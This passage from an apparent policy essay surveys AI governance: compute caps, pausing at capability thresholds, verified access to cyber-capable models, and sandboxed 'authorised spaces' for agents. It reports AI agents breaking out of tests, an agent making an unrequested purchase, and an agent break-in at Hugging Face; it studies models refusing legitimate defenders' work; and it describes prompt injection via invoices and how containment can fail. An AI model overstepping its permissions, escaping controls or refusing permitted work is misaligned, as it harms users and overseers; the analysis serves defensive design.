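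Aguirre mainly argues that governments can track chips far more easily than software. Anyone can copy a program, but advanced AI chips come from a supply chain with a handful of large companies, whose cooperation would be enough to verify limits on computing power. Manufacturers can also build in features that check where a chip is, stop it from connecting to chips outside an approved list, or shut it off when a licence runs out. Aguirre would also impose strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, on developers whose systems are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. Developers could avoid this liability by keeping a system weak, narrow or passive, which would give them a financial reason to build safer kinds of AI.

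He admits that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. As chips get faster, the limits will apply to ever smaller clusters, perhaps eventually to single processors. Better algorithms may force governments to lower the cap, or may make it irrelevant. He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance, even if the chips report only how much computing they do.

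The cap is also crude because it would block a model that could design vaccines along with one that could break into servers. This matters less to Aguirre, who wants to stop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and thinks narrower tools can deliver much of the benefit. Carlsmith is sympathetic to the aim but expects people would have to give up more than Aguirre hopes.

### Slowing down at a threshold

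Developers could instead keep building until tests reveal a dangerous ability, then stop until someone has shown that the next step is safe. Under the company policies described earlier, a developer that crosses such a threshold usually adds safeguards instead of stopping.

Carlsmith argues for keeping open the option of slowing down. Making each generation of AI safe takes time. If there are realistic situations in which humanity survives only by taking more time than a race allows, then anyone who rules out slowing down has, in effect, accepted that humanity dies in those situations. He thinks many opponents of restraint never confront this argument.

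Carlsmith also considers the harm of waiting. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, some of whom advanced AI might have saved, and he assumes a yearly risk of about 0.1 per cent that some other disaster ends civilisation. He estimates that another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks each year of delay could easily do this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and reaches a shorter limit of perhaps a few years at most. Much of their disagreement comes from the great weight Carlsmith gives to future generations.

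The same reasoning counts against demanding near-certainty before development resumes, because the other risks continue in the meantime. Carlsmith therefore prefers a series of checkpoints to one long pause. Each new level of ability would have its own achievable safety standard, and developers could continue once they met it.

Rival countries could sensibly hold back if each trusted the other to do the same. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country expects a 50 per cent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. If the rival races, the country has reason to race too. But if the rival goes slowly, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. Many people instead see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever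 the other does, and so think rival countries could never agree to hold back. Carlsmith's example depends on both governments believing the danger is that large, and he recognises that a government that doesn't believe this may race anyway.

A company that holds back alone can avoid falling behind only while its lead lasts. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of tests at Anthropic and OpenAI. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to hosting the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

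Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Meta's delay shows that a company will sometimes hold back a product on its own, but it is little evidence of whether the company would stay behind while a competitor overtook it, which is the problem coordination is supposed to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI did not promise each other to slow down either. Evaluators could tell the public when a company ought to slow down, but slowing down would still be up to the company.

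### Whether everyone would comply

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about rules within one country. A regulator can review a developer's safety evidence, keep its trade secrets confidential and approve the next step without building any AI itself, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. Rival powers would struggle to find a reviewer they both trust. If the United States had to explain a new model to an international body before continuing, it would expect the secrets to reach China. Those secrets could speed up any hidden project, and the pause would have to end sooner.

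Hidden projects are a serious problem because algorithms keep improving. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow this progress, since researchers also need computing power for experiments. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the current rate of improvement anywhere from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and at the top of that range the developer with a tenth of the computing power would catch up in about seven months.

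Governments could try to stop the research as well, but Carlsmith finds the surveillance this would require frightening. He also worries that enforcing a worldwide limit would concentrate power, especially if one country or coalition did it through military superiority. In 2024, Amodei proposed that democracies secure the chip supply chain, gain a clear advantage in AI and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported them. But democracies that restrain themselves may lose their lead to authoritarian states. Carlsmith still concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power, and that those years would be the most valuable for safety research.

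Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how long governments will be able to keep dangerous abilities out of AI models. He describes an agreement under which states ban training above a set amount of computation, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that would make the training limit useless. Each state would also have to let others verify that it complied.

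Barnett concentrates on training because it is much easier to control than use. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner cannot prove that every copy has been deleted. Training spreads copies across many chips and saves the model at many stages, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse the creation of such a model or progress in algorithms, and difficult to reverse the spread of chips to places nobody is tracking.

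Nobody knows how much of this would be too much, so Barnett wants governments to act early. He recommends locating existing chips, requiring location reporting in new ones, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, and making developers report dangerous abilities. He describes the present cost as relatively small, which may be true compared with the cost of a halt. But he also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and moving those buyers to cloud services. That would burden small companies that want their own hardware but will never build the models this precaution is meant to guard against.

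It is also hard to check whether developers filter their data as promised. By August 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how well the filtering worked. A regulator would need that information, and probably its own tests on the finished model, before treating a missing ability as a safeguard.

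### Gains made outside the base model

Even with perfect compliance, training may not settle what a model can do. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that a growing share of progress comes from improvements made without changing the base model. They classify these improvements by source. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and the others work at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

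An inference gain comes from using more computing power while a model runs, for example by letting it reason longer or combine many attempts. One such technique let Qwen3-4B, a small open model, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

Systems gains come from what people add to a model after its standard training, such as tools, elaborate instructions, teams of agents or extra training for a narrow task. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model tools including a code browser and a debugger. Goemans and colleagues describe it as the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability.

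An asset gain is an improvement that comes from something the developer and its testers never had. A government might connect a model to its secret records of unpatched software flaws, or let it practise in a restricted military test range. Outsiders can hardly measure the effect. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would, but it is unknown whether secret government data would have a similar effect.

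Because of these gains, a model that was safe at release may not stay safe. Testers can only try the tools they have thought of, with the computing power and data they have. After release, many more people experiment with the model, and once one of them finds a better arrangement of tools, others can easily copy it. The original test may have been accurate, but it measured a weaker system than the one people now use, even though the model's parameters have not changed. Future models may also keep learning during use, so their parameters would change too.

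Goemans and colleagues recommend asking what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of asking what the model can do. Developers would test again as new techniques appeared. The narrower question is better, but a threshold that depends on the user's budget and skill is harder to write into law than a single score.

Aguirre's proposal addresses part of the problem by limiting the computing a model uses while running as well as during training. But a small model could match a larger one by reasoning for longer and still stay far below his limits. A filtered model has a different weakness, because a user may be able to supply the missing knowledge, as the experiment with the passages showed.

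The base model still limits what these additions can achieve. Big Sleep and other famous examples used models at or near the frontier, and a debugger is of little use to a model that can't program. Goemans and colleagues accept that controls on the model should stay, but argue that even if the most extreme abilities remain out of reach, cheap improvements let more people reach less extreme but still dangerous ones. This seems right, and it makes filters and caps more useful for delaying the spread of an ability than for preventing it permanently.

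Limits on where a model may act have a similar weakness. An authorised space that holds an agent during testing may not hold the same agent once it has more time to reason or a new tool. Engineers would have to test the barriers again after each significant addition, just as developers would have to retest a model.

Whoever runs an agent usually decides how much computing power it gets and which tools and data it can use. Most of the gains that Goemans and colleagues describe therefore require something that the operator can withhold, record or take away. A developer that has published a model's parameters cannot control what other people add to the model.

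The operator's control doesn't help if someone else obtains the model. Because a few processors may be enough to run it, authorities would have to watch small clusters everywhere, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult. A thief who takes a model out of a sealed environment gets all its abilities without the environment's barriers, but would still have to add any dangerous ability the developer had left out.

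## The same request from an attacker and a defender

A developer that leaves hacking skill out of a model denies it to defenders as well as attackers. Refusals could be more selective, but that depends on the two remaining premises, that a model or filter can recognise danger from the text of a request and that the burden on legitimate users is acceptable. Computer security is a hard test of both because defenders spend much of their time analysing attacks.

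### Refusals in a student competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students protect live computer systems while professionals attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 exchanges with language models from this competition. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models. They treat every refusal as a mistake because everyone who wrote the prompts had permission to defend the system.

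Each exchange was a single prompt and answer. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024. A program searched the answers for typical phrases such as "I can't help", and the researchers counted flat refusals together with deflections and vague answers that left out usable detail. By this count, the models refused 291 times, or 12.2 per cent of the time. Claude refused 19.5 per cent of prompts, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 6.6 per cent. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary for Scale's website, calls the 12.2 per cent "outright" refusals, but the paper's figure also includes deflections and vague answers.

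The models refused most often when students asked for help with system hardening (closing off weaknesses in a system's settings), turning down 43.8 per cent of requests. They refused 34.3 per cent of requests for help with analysing malicious software, 22.7 per cent for assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9 per cent for responding to an incident. They never refused to help with log analysis (reading the records of what a system has done).

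The models refused 30.5 per cent of prompts that contained one of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of the others. The others appear to be all the remaining prompts, many of which may have asked for something less alarming, although the paper describes them as equivalent in meaning. Attack words and claims of authorisation alone predicted refusals little better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning predicted them much better. The models seem to have reacted to a prompt's overall resemblance to harmful requests, which defenders' prompts often share.

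The models refused more often when a prompt claimed that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8 per cent of prompts with phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized", and 11.6 per cent of prompts without them. When the researchers had such prompts reworded to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. The researchers suspect that models learn to treat these claims as suspicious because attackers make them too. If so, that is reasonable, since a model can't check whether the claim is true.

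This part of the study is weaker than it looks. Judging by the published percentages, only about one prompt in twenty included a claim of authorisation, and the phrases counted as claims included "our network" and "competition". The highest rate in the study, 50 per cent for prompts with both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, seems to rest on about ten prompts. The researchers also don't report resending the refused prompts unchanged as a comparison, and a model may well answer a prompt on the second try after refusing it on the first.

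The overall rate is probably too high as well. In a sample of 200 answers, the program counted 50 per cent as refusals and human reviewers counted 35 per cent, so the researchers call their rates upper bounds. The gap may be partly because the program counted any answer containing the words "potentially malicious" as a refusal, and a helpful analysis of a suspicious file could easily contain them.

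The study supports only the narrow conclusion that these models could not reliably tell a defender from an attacker by reading one prompt. It cannot settle whether the burden is acceptable, because none of the users were attackers and so it couldn't measure how much harm the same refusals would have prevented. It also doesn't measure how much the refusals hindered the students. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its score, but the paper reports no result. Refusal rates from 2024 models are also weak evidence of the rates in 2026, by which time developers had changed both the models and the filters around them.

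### Refusals during a real attack

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in that turned out to be by OpenAI's agents. Its staff first tried to use leading commercial language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Log analysis was the one task that Scale's students could always get help with.

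The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. They say the work took hours instead of the usual days, and that keeping the attacker's data and the company's stolen credentials in-house was another advantage. They also wrote that their experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Their chief executive, Clément Delangue, whose company's business depends on open models, was harsher. In Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), he described closed American models as dangerous to rely on during an attack.

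In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who works for Cisco's security research group, Talos, uses this case to argue that safeguards hinder defenders while attackers avoid them. When a model refuses, he writes, an analyst has to do the work by hand, while an attacker picks a model that doesn't refuse. He advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a less restricted one ready. He calls the goal "operational sovereignty", meaning the final say over what one's own AI may do.

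Cisco sells security products, so it benefits when security teams worry about their tools. It also benefits from restricted access. It was among the first companies to get Anthropic's Mythos, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*, and TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists it among the companies that can build OpenAI's cyber abilities into their products. Bianco may still be right, but he gives no figures for the penalty. He says that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, and Hugging Face doesn't say by how much. He also thinks open models have nearly caught up at reasoning. If they have, refusals do little to stop attackers, but they also do little to hinder a defender who has an open model ready.

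Smaller annoyances are probably more common. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Anthropic's coding tool to look for interesting patterns in new settings in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The tool blocked the request as a suspected breach of the company's usage policy. This is one person's experience, but Anthropic has admitted that its filters catch harmless programming requests.

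In much security work, the content of a request doesn't show whether it is dangerous. The burden on users is harder to judge, though it clearly falls most heavily on people who must respond quickly to real attacks.

### Checking the person as well as the words

Campbell suggests that developers should rely on a signal from the system, instead of a claim in the prompt, to establish that a user is authorised. For example, an account could carry proof that its owner is a defender.

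In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), Evžen Wybitul of ETH Zurich points out that a filter with no reliable information about users will refuse some legitimate ones and let through attackers who split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. He proposes refusing borderline requests by default and letting people unlock them by proving who they are.

In the retailer's case, the developer would first sort risky outputs into categories and choose a credential for each. A working demonstration of a break-in would need a credential, but an explanation of what a software update fixes might not. In an earlier version of the proposal, Wybitul put all cybersecurity beyond the most basic textbooks into a high-risk category. To get outputs in that category, the retailer's engineer would need a work email address and confirmation from an authorised representative of the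 company. Outside firms that already verify identities would check these credentials.

The engineer then asks the agent to find a flaw and prove that it is real. As the model produces its answer, a classifier flags the output as high-risk. The system checks the engineer's credential, lets the agent continue and keeps a log. A user without the credential who sends the same words gets a refusal and a message saying which credential would unlock the answer. If the classification is uncertain, the system can let the model finish but review the answer before the user sees it. The provider can also tighten the limits on users who keep breaking the rules.

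The classifier still has to recognise the subject of an output, but its task is much easier because it no longer has to infer the user's intentions. Wybitul considers three ways to do this. One is for the provider to train a separate model for each group of users, which would be secure but expensive. Another is to use filters like those already used with commercial models, though a filter weaker than the model may miss things.

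His own idea is to store each kind of sensitive knowledge in a small module inside the model, so that using the knowledge automatically triggers the credential check. An attacker who stopped the module from activating would lose the knowledge too. This resembles the separate database that O'Brien and colleagues suggested for trusted users, but nobody has tested it for this purpose.

Wybitul expects the burden of verification to be small. A basic identity check costs less than $2 per user. He estimates from Anthropic's data that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. He gives no estimate for computer security, where the share would probably be higher because programming is one of the main uses of these models and much of it touches on security.

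Wybitul also argues that verification cannot make things worse for people whose requests a provider already refuses, since it gives them a way to get an answer where they had none. This is right for users but less clear for safety, because a refusal that applies to everyone also stops a thief with a stolen credential. Wybitul replies that providers can make the checks strict enough to deter nearly all attackers, but he has no evidence on how strict they would have to be.

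Credentials suit the microbe example better in one respect. Governments already certify laboratories to handle dangerous pathogens, so a developer could rely on those certificates instead of inventing its own test of trustworthiness. But withdrawing a biologist's access after the model has given a dangerous answer would be too late. Logs would still help investigators find out who had asked.

### Restricted access in practice

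OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and less restricted models for a few organisations. In April it added tiers for people willing to prove they were defenders. It wanted to get its tools to as many defenders as it could verify. At the time, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview, the first model of its class, too dangerous to release widely. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given the model to only about 40 organisations.

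OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak, and in August it split the programme into two tiers, Blue and Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) links the change to defenders' complaints that the leading models refuse too often. Under Blue, some general models refuse less often when approved users ask for help with defensive work, such as studying malicious software. Red adds specialised security models and allows authorised testers to attack systems and write exploits. OpenAI requires stricter approval for its more capable models. Blue users get the flagship, GPT-6 Astra, only with its ordinary safeguards, and even Red organisations need separate permission for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber.

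The retailer's engineer would therefore need Red to prove the flaw. She would have to apply through her company, since OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications. Individuals can apply for Blue if they are adults with a paid account, pass an identity check and log in with a physical security key. Even after approval, the model keeps its usual refusals until someone turns on the weaker ones for a particular task or project. This precaution is sensible because an engineer doesn't need a model that will write exploits when she is writing an email.

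Anthropic's main method is still to release one model in two versions, Fable for the public and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. The gap came from tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered. The stricter safeguards make a negligible difference to most scientists, though they might hinder a virologist much more.

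Security teams apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. It gained three tiers in October and now covers Mythos as well as the Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Life scientists have a similar programme. According to an approval email that a recipient posted online, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), the approval covers one organisation and only the uses described in its application. Anthropic monitors the account and can narrow or withdraw the approval if the work goes beyond those uses.

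Verified defenders may still be refused some requests. *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an earlier Anthropic description of the programme, separates dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, from activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Defenders could apply to unlock the dual-use work, but the ordinary application didn't unlock the second category. The developer therefore still relies on a request's content when it indicates intent, and checks who is asking when it doesn't.

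### Stolen credentials and monitored accounts

An attacker can steal an approved account, lie on an application, or work for a legitimately approved company. This is a serious objection to verified-user access because approved accounts get fewer refusals than ordinary ones. Physical keys make accounts harder to steal, and OpenAI required existing individual users to have one by 1 October 2026. But a dishonest employee already has the key, so the provider has to rely on monitoring to notice that someone is using a retailer's account to attack a bank.

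Monitoring requires keeping records of what users do, as Anthropic does for 30 days by default. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* explains that requests to a cyber-verified model through the Cursor code editor run with Cursor's privacy mode off. Wybitul himself warns that tying people's identities to their questions creates risks of surveillance and leaks.

Hugging Face liked its open model partly because it kept stolen credentials inside the company, which an approved account with a commercial provider would not have done. Anthropic plans a system that runs automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, some verified customers can continue under existing agreements that Anthropic keeps no data, but this leaves Anthropic with less evidence if one of them turns out to be dishonest.

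A company under attack also can't wait for someone to review its application. Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a suitable model and have it ready before an attack, and the same advice applies to getting approval.

### Who is left out

Strict checks favour organisations that already look respectable. By June 2026, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to about 200, including power, water and healthcare companies (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). The article also cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access. But SecurityWeek reports that the continuing expansion, which involves the US government, focuses on critical infrastructure organisations that meet strict security requirements. A small water company with poor security may not meet them,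 although it probably needs the help more than a large one.

Foreign researchers face a further obstacle if the credential doesn't exist in their country. Wybitul suggests that providers work with regional authorities and review such cases by hand. Providers could also let people benefit from a model without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building Mythos into security tools that defenders already use. This could help the retailer, which mainly wants a secure server and may not care who operates the model. It is less useful to an independent researcher in Nairobi who wants to investigate something the tool's maker didn't anticipate.

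### Who decides

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models. Axios notes that restricting access benefits Anthropic and OpenAI commercially, since they can sell their most capable models while keeping them from criminals.

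Anthropic also has its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic therefore decides which security companies may use a model that it uses to compete with some of them. An outsider would want some assurance that Anthropic isn't abusing this position, even without suspecting that it is. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider "cybersecurity ecosystem". This criterion is vague enough to justify almost any decision and will tend to favour large applicants.

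Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from an American foreign-policy think tank, notes that the suspension of Fable 5 came after a public clash between Anthropic and the government over military use of the company's models. If government officials can decide who gets a model, they can use access to reward or punish companies and other countries. Those countries may then turn to Chinese models.

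An approved list of users makes political interference easier to aim at particular users and harder for everyone else to notice, though the government can interfere without one, as it did when it shut down a public product. RUSI asks who sets the access tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse excluded users have. An independent body could address these questions by issuing credentials under public rules and hearing appeals. Developers could all accept the same credential instead of running separate application processes. They would still decide which models to offer but would have less influence over which defenders could use them.

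More broadly, Stimson objects that restricting access puts control over AI in a few hands and distracts governments from making computer systems more secure. It cites an estimate that open models lag six to nine months behind the best closed ones, which would mean an open equivalent of Mythos within a year. It would rather governments spend money and attention on fixing vulnerabilities faster and on supporting open models.

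The lag is a good argument against relying on restrictions permanently, but a weaker one against restricting a new model for a few months. Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. It mentions that the US administration proposed cutting its cybersecurity agency's budget by $700 million, but doesn't show that attention to AI restrictions caused the proposed cut. Governments can restrict access and pay for better defences at the same time.

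The objection about power also depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone, no company would have needed its permission. Given how worried Anthropic was about the model, though, it seems more likely that it would have released Mythos to nobody, which would have concentrated power even more by leaving the ability with Anthropic alone. If so, restricted access concentrated power less than the alternative, though this excuse becomes weaker the longer Anthropic keeps its list of approved users without explaining how it chose them.

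### A limit on people

Verified-user access limits who may use an ability, so it does not fit wholly under either capability restraint or controllability. For the public, it works much like capability restraint. If a stranger asks Fable to break into the retailer's server, Fable refuses, and that refusal has the same weaknesses as any other. The approved engineer can use the ability, but the provider keeps some of the tools of controllability, such as logging her work and withdrawing her access.

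Those tools apply to her account more than to what the agent is doing at a given moment. OpenAI's terms require her to use Daybreak only on systems she owns or has permission to test, but the terms don't stop a program from connecting to a server. If she mistypes the address, her credential is still valid, and the agent may break into a stranger's server unless a barrier outside the model also limits its targets.

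## Authorised spaces: limiting where a system may act

An authorised space could stop the agent even if the engineer mistyped the address. Her company would list the servers that the agent's machine can connect to, and a firewall would block every other connection. The firewall would apply the same list regardless of what she requested or why, so it would also restrict a thief using her credential.

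Engineers have confined ordinary software in similar ways for decades. Agents are harder to confine because they choose their own steps, so the people who set the limits don't know in advance what an agent will try to do.

### Building a space for an invoice agent

Suppose the online retailer receives several hundred invoices a week. It wants an agent to read each one, match it to an order and prepare the payment, but never to send money. The retailer can write this into the agent's instructions, but it also needs limits that hold even when the agent ignores them. Apollo Research cites a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases.

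It starts by isolating the agent on a machine that holds copies of the invoices and orders and has no route to the customer database or the website. If the agent goes wrong, it can damage only what is on that machine or connected to it.

Next, the retailer grants the agent the least privilege the task requires. The agent can read invoices and orders and add draft payments to a queue. It can't release a payment, because the key the bank requires is on another system that the agent can't reach. Giving the agent the key and a rule about when to use it would be less safe, because anyone who took over the agent would also have the key.

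The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical agent with too much access. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises one of the agent's minor tools. Through the agent, the attacker can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because they record a trusted agent's actions. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority.

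The invoice agent proves its identity with a credential, a digital key that the retailer issues for one batch of invoices. The key expires when the batch is finished, so a thief who copies it can use it only briefly. The system also checks the agent's permissions at every request, because a check made only at start-up may be out of date by the time an attacker has taken over part of the system.

Network limits let the machine connect only to the invoice store and the payment queue. This helps against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it will read. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction to send the retailer's price list to an outside address. Even if the agent obeys, it can't connect to that address to send the list.

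The retailer also sets spending and rate limits. The queue might accept 200 drafts a day and no more than $50,000 in total. These limits don't separate good payments from bad ones, but they cap the loss and give people time to notice it.

A person then has to approve each payment before it goes out. A Chinese legal article published by Mondaq describes how this approval should work. The agent may collect documents, calculate amounts and point out anything unusual, but the department that ordered the goods and the finance department both approve the payment, and managers also approve large ones. If nobody answers in time, the system refuses the payment. An approval covers one exact payment, so a change to the amount or the account requires a new one. Otherwise the system could make a different payment from the one approved. The approver should see what the agent wants to do, which data it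 used, its stated reasons and whether the step is reversible.

Under the article's proposal, an agent could not delete audit records or raise its own permissions, even with approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, it would skip the check whenever it mistook a fraudulent payment for a routine one.

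Logs, kept on a system that the agent can't alter, record each request and decision. They let the retailer work out afterwards what happened, but are less useful for stopping a bad payment in time. The agencies warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and that their logs are so long and repetitive that important entries are hard to find.

Finally, the retailer makes as many actions as possible reversible. It keeps earlier versions of its records and holds approved payments overnight before the bank sends them. Matching invoices needs no approval because staff can correct a wrong match the next day. Releasing a payment still requires approval, since money that has reached a thief's account may not be recoverable.

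With these controls in place, a fraudulent invoice can still lead to a fraudulent draft, but the agent can't turn the draft into a payment. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Invoices contain bank details, so even this agent might not meet that standard.

### Starting from the deployment

Not every agent needs all of these controls. Apollo's framework for choosing among them has three parts: deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context means what a system is for and where it works. An army might use one system to transcribe old documents and another to help select targets. Both work in the same setting, but a mistake by the second could kill people.

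Apollo calls a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and spread before anyone has time to respond, for example because many systems depend on one another. It suggests critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as candidates. It would rule out some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

An organisation that decides to go ahead then reviews affordances and permissions. The invoice agent's connection to the payment queue is an affordance, and its permission allows it to add drafts to the queue but not release them. Apollo wants organisations to consider every action an affordance makes possible, including unintended ones, and to repeat the review regularly and whenever the risk changes.

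Apollo would in principle prefer to start from capabilities, but it finds too little agreement about them to base rules on. Researchers disagree about which abilities would let a system escape human control and what those abilities consist of, such as whether a system would have to be able to copy itself. Nobody knows how much of an ability is too much. In 2025, Anthropic set one threshold for AI research at fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, while Google DeepMind set one at a substantial acceleration of AI progress. Abilities that are each below a threshold might also be dangerous in combination.

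A retailer can decide whether to give its agent credentials for a bank account, even though it can't settle any of these questions. This is a good reason to start with permissions, though a more capable system still needs a stronger barrier.

Apollo itself expects the framework to become less effective over time. Limits on what a system may do make it less useful, so companies and governments will have growing reasons to loosen them as systems improve. More advanced systems might also get around the limits in unforeseen ways.

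### What the argument assumes

The case for authorised spaces depends on four claims:

- A system needs a channel into the world to do harm.
- People can list these channels and put a gate on each.
- A gate can work without judging anyone's intentions.
- The gate holds against the system behind it.

Harm seems to need a channel, and in the microbe example that channel is the person who reads the answer. A gate between the system and that person would have to examine the answer's content, which would make it another filter. Authorised spaces are therefore mainly useful against harmful actions.

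### Listing the channels

The invoice agent has two connections, and the retailer can check both. An agent that writes software is much harder to confine, because it runs programs, installs components that other people wrote and may need a new online service during a task. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that lists of allowed tools and commands may be incomplete or out of date, that some tools load new code while they run, and that tools may act outside the area an organisation monitors.

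Keeping the list up to date also takes work, and even a complete list of channels is of little use if it is so inconvenient that people stop using it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about the company's coding agent, describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability. Users who tire of permission requests can switch them all off, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

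*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026), an April preprint, describes this problem as a mismatch between what a system can do and what the rules cover. How the system is built determines what it can do. Its owners write the rules separately, often at a different time and with different people, so the two rarely match. Some of the system's actions then have no rule, and this is where incidents happen. McCann calls rules about actions the system can't take "theater". If the retailer wrote a detailed policy on how its agent should release payments, the policy would be theater, because the agent can't release any. Such a policy does no direct harm, but it may give the retailer a false sense of security.

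In McCann's example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks its outgoing email for sensitive information, but the agent can also send data from the database through the browser, which the filter doesn't cover. The owners could add a filter to the browser, but they would face the same problem with the next tool they added.

McCann's solution is to build the system so that its programs can't act directly. A program could only produce a structured request, such as "draft a payment of this amount to this supplier", and a single gate would carry out or refuse every request. The system could therefore do nothing that the gate hadn't checked. Operating systems already work somewhat like this when a program requests access to a file.

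The checks add almost no delay. In McCann's small timing test, an action took a median of 0.23 milliseconds with the checks and 0.24 without them. Rebuilding the software would be a bigger burden, and he concedes that most existing agent frameworks would need it because they let programs act directly. McCann works for Mashin, which has a commercial interest in this kind of design.

### What Rice's theorem establishes

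McCann argues that the alternative, letting programs act directly and checking whether their behaviour follows the rules, can never fully work. He relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about the limits of computing. The theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its code, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. Never breaking the payment rules is one such property, so nobody can build a perfect checker for all programs in a general-purpose programming language.

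This leaves a lot of room for imperfect checkers. A cautious one could reject every program it can't prove safe, which would block some harmless programs but let no bad ones through. McCann acknowledges that an organisation could also restrict its agents to a simpler language whose programs it can check completely. The theorem also doesn't establish how often an imperfect checker makes mistakes, which is what the retailer would want to know.

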